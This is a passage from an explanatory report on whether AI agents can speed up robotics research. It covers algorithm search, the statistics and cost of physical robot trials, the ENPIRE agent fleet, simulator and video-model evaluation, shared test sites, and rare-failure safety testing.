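| Combining known methods | The sidestepping planner and collision filter in Zhang and colleagues' study, merged networks in Yu's study, control programs in *CaP-X* and *RHO* |
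| Finding a new learning algorithm | None |

Researchers have begun using language models to search for new algorithms. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes agents that started from an existing reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, tested 64 candidates, and improved results in mathematics. That work modified a known method and did not involve robots. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what Davidson has in mind. Its prompt calls for a "completely new" algorithm, excludes the main existing families, and includes a simulated running robot among the tasks. But the stated goal is a higher total reward, so a successful algorithm would help with the data shortage only if it also learned from less experience.

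DiscoRL did find a new learning rule, but people designed its search, and no agent proposed ideas or chose experiments.

None of these studies shows an agent discovering a large, general gain in sample efficiency. Eureka's rewards produced better policies from the same amount of simulated practice, but each reward worked for only one task. The code-writing systems needed no robot demonstrations, but people came up with that approach, and it doesn't teach a robot to learn faster.

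The studies also gave agents little reason to look for such a gain. Eureka kept the learning algorithm fixed, and Zhang and colleagues' rules kept the amount of demonstration data roughly constant. Simulated practice is so easy to generate that an agent gains little by using less of it. The fact that agents didn't make such a discovery is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't.

A more direct test would limit each policy to a small amount of experience and have agents search for an algorithm that learned many different tasks well despite that limit. If each experiment took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, as it did for Smith and colleagues' robot dog, a four-processor workstation like Khandelwal and Gupta's could run 288 experiments a day in simulation.

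## Experiments on real robots as a limit on automated research

A workstation can run hundreds of simulated robot experiments a day, but eventually somebody has to try the result on a real robot. Inference Magazine argues that this sets robotics apart from AI research. A company can test an automated AI researcher entirely on computers, but it needs expensive real-world trials to find out whether an automated robotics researcher has designed a better algorithm. Fast progress in AI software therefore doesn't guarantee equally fast progress in robots. The difference in speed depends on how many trials the research needs and how much of each research cycle they take up.

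### The steps of a trial

A physical experiment has five steps, and software can speed up some of them much more than others.

| Step | What it involves | Can it run faster than real time? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | Arrange the scene, position the cameras, write programs for scoring and resetting | The programming can |
| Run | The robot attempts the task | No |
| Judge | Decide whether the attempt succeeded | Yes, a program can do it in a fraction of a second |
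| Reset | Put the objects back | No, but a robot can do it without a person |
| Repair | Restart motors, retrieve dropped objects, replace broken parts | Only the diagnosis can |

Running the robot at double speed would change the experiment, because objects slip and swing differently when they move faster. More robots can run more trials at once, but they don't shorten any single trial.

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automated most of these steps for a small robot arm that moved objects in a toy sink, opened and closed a drawer, and handled cloth. An image model trained on about 1,000 pictures, collected in less than ten minutes, judged each attempt. A second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, put the objects back. If that policy failed repeatedly or a motor wouldn't restart, the system called a person.

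The arm completed about 500 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times. That is one trial every 2.9 minutes, which is no faster than a person. Zhou and colleagues report that testing a policy called OpenVLA by hand took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of labour, or roughly 2.4 minutes per trial. The automated system saves labour and works through the night. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human effort, provided that the robot can undo the task, as it can with opening a drawer but not with cracking an egg.

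### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. If their true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that two equally good policies would appear to differ in only one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The next table assumes two minutes per trial.

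| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per policy | Robot-hours for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 85% | 24 | 1.6 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 13 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 | 29 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 | 154 |

Testing takes longer as robots improve, because further improvements are smaller and harder to detect. An arm running 500 trials a day could tell an 80 percent success rate from a 90 percent one in less than a day, but would need more than nine days to tell 98 percent from 99. Customers would notice even the smaller difference, since it halves the number of failures.

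Many published robot experiments have far too few trials to distinguish policies that perform similarly. Even *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest studies of physical robots, used 25 trials per task to compare policies trained on the same demonstrations. Standard errors for single tasks were as high as 10 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a policy that hardly works but too large to measure a small improvement.

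A company with 100 robots could still finish the 154 robot-hours of testing for a single comparison in about an hour and a half. But an automated researcher would test many ideas. Giving 100 candidate policies 2,300 trials each would take one robot 319 days, or 100 robots a little over three days. A sensible researcher would drop the worst candidates after a few trials and retest the apparent winners, since some would have scored well by luck, as Yu's merged policy did.

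### The limit on the whole research cycle

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, also applies to a research cycle. If a fraction $f$ of the cycle is physical and software makes the rest $s$ times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{f+(1-f)/s}.$$

If a ten-day research cycle includes three days of robot tests, AI could speed up the cycle by at most about 3.3 times, because the tests would still take three days even if AI did all the other work instantly.

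| Physical share of the cycle | Gain if software work is 10 times as fast | Gain if software work is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

Nobody has measured the physical share for robotics as a whole, and it must vary widely. It was small for the walking robots that trained in simulation and needed only brief hardware checks, but it would be larger for a policy that learns from its own practice on a real robot.

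The share of research time spent on robot tests can also shrink. With ten times as many robots, the three days of tests might take seven hours, and the limit on the speedup would rise from 3.3 times to 33. More robots help with trials that can run side by side, but they don't shorten a test of whether a new robot hand survives a month of use. Automated researchers could also spend much more effort on choosing each experiment. When analysis is quick and robot time is scarce, it makes sense to analyse every failed grasp at length before trying again.

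### Agents running a fleet of robots

The agents in the previous section improved policies only in simulation. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents do the same kind of research on physical robots. The team, which came from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley and included Goldberg, published the project in June. They used eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer with one graphics processor, and its own agent.

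With help from people, agents first built a test environment for each task. They set limits on the robot's movements and wrote programs to score attempts and reset the task. To write a scoring program, an agent received a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and a target for accuracy and speed. For threading a zip tie, the program checked from two camera views that the strap passed through the head, because one view could be misleading. For inserting a pin, it combined the pin's alignment in the image with the gripper's height and an estimate of the contact force.

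The reset programs combined existing tools for finding objects, planning movements and gripping. They usually returned the robot to the start of the hardest part of the task. In the pin task, the reset program picked up a pin and held it over the hole before each attempt. This saved robot time, but the success rate covers only the insertion. The grippers also limited their force, so a misaligned pin stalled the robot instead of breaking something.

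In the second stage, the agents could no longer change the scoring or reset programs. They were told to reach 100 percent success over 50 consecutive attempts. They read research papers, edited the training code, ran it on the robots and shared their results through Git, a system programmers use to exchange code. They didn't need a person's permission for individual commands, but the paper's acknowledgements list five people for operating the fleet, so somebody was presumably still looking after the hardware.

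Xiao and colleagues used four main tasks:

- pushing a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T)
- putting pins into 4 mm holes
- seating a graphics card in a motherboard
- cutting the tail off a zip tie

They report 99 percent success on tasks including Push-T, pins and zip ties, and a high but unspecified rate for the graphics card.

The difference between simulation and a physical robot was clearest on Push-T. Xiao and colleagues asked agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to write a control program for the task. All three solved it in simulation. GPT-5.5 and Claude reached 95 percent success within about two hours, and Kimi took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. The team attributes this to friction and robot movements that vary between trials and between machines, which make it hard for an agent to tell whether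 its latest change helped.

For the pin task, the agents could train neural networks, and they tried imitation learning, several kinds of reinforcement learning, and mixtures of the two. In one run, the largest single improvement, 10.8 percentage points, came from adding a training term that kept the policy close to the demonstrations. Changing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) added 0.9 points, and correcting the robot's low-level controller added 1.3. These are all known techniques. The smaller gains are hard to verify, since confirming a 0.9-point improvement at a success rate near 98 percent would take almost 3,000 trials per version.

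Some of what the agents learned from the pin experiments was useful for another task. They wrote a summary of what had worked, and new agents that received it, without the old data or trained networks, reached a high success rate at inserting the graphics card. This suggests that automated researchers could need fewer trials as they gain experience, at least when the tasks are similar.

### What the extra robots contributed

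Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to solve Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time to solve the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The eight robots solved Push-T about 2.5 times as fast but used about 16 robot-hours instead of five. By Amdahl's law, eight robots would give that speedup if about 31 percent of the work couldn't be divided among them.

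Each robot also spent a smaller share of its time running experiments as the fleet grew, because the agents spent more time reading and summarising each other's work. Robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. The text the models processed per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, but much more steeply from four to eight.

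For these tasks, then, the robots weren't the main bottleneck. Faster AI models would probably have shortened the work further without more hardware. But the tasks were short and easy to score, and the robots could reset them unaided. A task like making a bed would take the robot longer and be harder to reset.

### Ninety-nine percent with eight retries

Xiao and colleagues count a trial as a success if the robot completes the task with up to eight retries. A robot that misses the hole five times and then gets the pin in has therefore succeeded. If each attempt had an independent probability $q$ of success, the reported rate would be

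$$1-(1-q)^9=0.99,$$

which gives $q\approx0.40$. A policy that fails six times out of ten could reach 99 percent in this way.

The real attempts aren't independent, because the policy observes the result of each failure before it tries again. If it corrects its aim, the first attempt could succeed less than 40 percent of the time. But if it fails repeatedly on the same awkward pin, the first attempt must succeed more often than 40 percent to produce the same total. The 99 percent figure therefore doesn't establish how reliable a single attempt is.

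The team argues that recovering from mistakes matters as much as precision in real use. That is reasonable for pins, where a miss wastes a few seconds, but it doesn't apply to pouring coffee or carrying a glass, where the first failure ends the task.

The target of 50 successes in a row is also easier to reach than it seems. A policy that succeeds 95 percent of the time, retries included, has an 8 percent chance of passing any particular set of 50, so an agent that keeps testing will eventually get 50 in a row by luck.

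### Testing in a simulator

Researchers can save robot time by testing policies in a simulator and trying only the best ones on hardware. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for such tests. The policies had been trained on real data, so the simulator was needed only to test them. The team used existing robot recordings to adjust the simulated arm until it moved like the real one when given the same commands, and put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects.

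They measured how well simulated scores matched real ones in two ways. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The second measure, mean maximum rank violation, looks at policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ among $N$ policies, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\in W_i}|R_i-R_j|,$$

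where $W_i$ contains the policies that the simulator ranks wrongly relative to $i$. A policy with no such errors adds zero. Lower values are better, and swapping two policies with nearly equal success rates adds very little.

Across three tasks with Google's robot, the simulator's results had an average correlation of 0.92 with real results and an average rank violation of 0.056. Prediction error on recorded demonstrations was a much worse guide, with a correlation of 0.31 and a rank violation of 0.375. The simulator ran about seven times as fast as real tests on one graphics card. At that speed, the tests needed to tell a 98 percent success rate from 99 percent, which take 154 robot-hours, would take 22 hours on one card or 13 minutes on 100.

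These results are less reassuring for a researcher choosing between two good policies. The six policies compared included one from the very beginning of training and another from 15 percent of the way through, and policies that differ so widely are much easier to rank. A rank violation of 0.056 could also reflect a serious mistake, because ranking two of the six policies in the wrong order would produce that value if their real success rates were 17 points apart. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

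A simulator can also understate one policy's performance more than another's. One policy that Li and colleagues tested never succeeded at a task when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3 percent of the time after they adjusted the colours. Zhou and colleagues later found that such visual differences affected some policies more than others and made SIMPLER's rankings inconsistent. The SIMPLER team never meant the simulator to replace real tests. Its scenes contain mostly rigid objects, so it can't help much with cloth or liquids.

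Automated research might weaken the correlation between performance in simulation and on real robots. Li and colleagues tested policies that nobody had tuned to score well in their simulator, but an agent that kept the best of thousands of policies would tend to select those that benefited from the simulator's errors.

Researchers can also use a simulator to get more information from each real trial. They rerun every real trial in simulation from the same starting position, then use many more simulated trials to correct for starting positions that were unusually easy or difficult. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results of individual trials, this multiplies the number of real trials needed by $1-\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the number roughly in half. But predicting individual trials is harder than ranking policies, so the 0.92 from SIMPLER can't be used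 in this formula.

### Testing in a video model

Researchers can also test policies in a learned world model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Veo video model on robot recordings to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement. They let policies control this simulated robot, then checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

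The model ranked the policies accurately in familiar conditions. The team then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, and recreated the changes with real props. For the best policy, the predicted and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and soft toys on the table the least. These figures come from only a handful of conditions, so another test could easily produce somewhat higher or lower ones.

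The model also underestimated the policies' performance, whereas Gao and colleagues often found that DreamDojo overestimated it. A researcher could still use the model to choose between policies, but not to decide whether one is reliable enough to sell. The model sometimes made an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Contact with small objects was especially hard to predict, which is a serious weakness for research on dexterity.

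Each trial generated by the video model lasted eight seconds, and people watched the videos to judge the results. Choromanski and colleagues expect AI models to take over the judging. They say that predicting a minute or more of consistent video is still difficult. The approach saves time on real robots only after researchers have collected a large set of robot recordings to train the video model.

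### Shared test sites

Laboratories can also divide physical testing among themselves. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised tests at seven institutions that had the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chose any task, ran two policies in turn from nearly the same starting position, and judged which was better without knowing which was which. The team combined 612 of these comparisons into a ranking of seven policies.

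To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The pairwise comparisons came closer to this exhaustive ranking than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good approximation. The advantage came from variety, which also mattered more than repetition in training data. But when evaluators choose their own tasks, they can't easily isolate the effect of one change, such as a different camera angle, as researchers often need to do.

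Nguyen and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale in September and October 2026. They employed up to 30 full-time operators, who made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in 41 days. The eight systems included general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did about as well as specialised robot policies. None succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any task category.

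Random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons put 90 percent of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full dataset, and reaching 95 percent took about 4,800 comparisons. These figures probably understate the testing needed, because each subset is part of the dataset it is compared with. When the team split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems on each, the two rankings agreed on about 85 percent of pairs for two types of robot but only 59 percent for a third, not much better than guessing.

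Better planning reduced the number of comparisons needed from about 1,000, when pairs of policies were chosen at random, to 400 to 500, when a program chose the pairs whose order was most uncertain. Automated researchers could do this kind of planning without using a robot. Scoring partial progress also helps, because it can distinguish between policies that all fail. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, five policies failed every trial on a humanoid, but their average progress ranged from 13 to 23 percent.

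However, researchers may not be able to answer their own questions from a shared ranking. On one robot arm, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 ranked last of five policies when used without further training, but first after training on 100 demonstrations of each task. The tasks and starting versions also differed between the two rankings, so the training alone may not explain the change. Still, a researcher who relied on the first ranking would have discarded the policy that did best in the second.

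### Rare failures and self-driving cars

All these methods compare how often policies succeed. Before robots can work around people, companies also have to show that dangerous failures are rare. If a failure has probability $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is about $e^{-rn}$. For that chance to fall to 5 percent, a robot needs

$$n\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

hours without a failure. Showing that a robot causes an injury less than once in 10,000 hours therefore takes 30,000 hours without one. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day could finish in two days. For an injury once in 10 million hours, the same fleet would need about five years.

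Self-driving cars have to meet an even higher standard. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its software does better. A thousand cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 16 months to cover that distance. A major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete.

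According to Transformer's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's case study, the development of self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours because each round of learning was slow. Sceptics see this history as a warning about other physical work, and expect automated researchers to face the same slow rounds of learning.

Davidson and others who expect fast progress reply that a better algorithm would need far less practice, just as teenagers need relatively little to learn to drive. This is a good argument that robots could learn from less data, but developers would still need to show that a trained robot is reliable. A short driving test is enough for a teenager partly because millions of earlier drivers have shown how people who pass it usually behave. A new robot policy has no such record, and it may fail in ways no person would.

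A stronger reply is that most robot jobs don't need a car's level of safety. If a robot drops one towel in a hundred, someone can pick it up. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison fits robots that lift patients or cook on a gas stove much better than robots that sort parcels. Companies that start with narrow jobs, as Goldberg proposes, would also build up a safety record.

Simulated tests can help find dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. Developers already test self-driving software in simulators, and Choromanski and colleagues used their video model to search for hazards in household scenes. In one scene, the simulated robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. In another, it reached for a block and touched a person's hand. The team reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. A search like this can find in an afternoon a fault that might take years to appear in use, but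 it can't show how often the remaining faults will occur.
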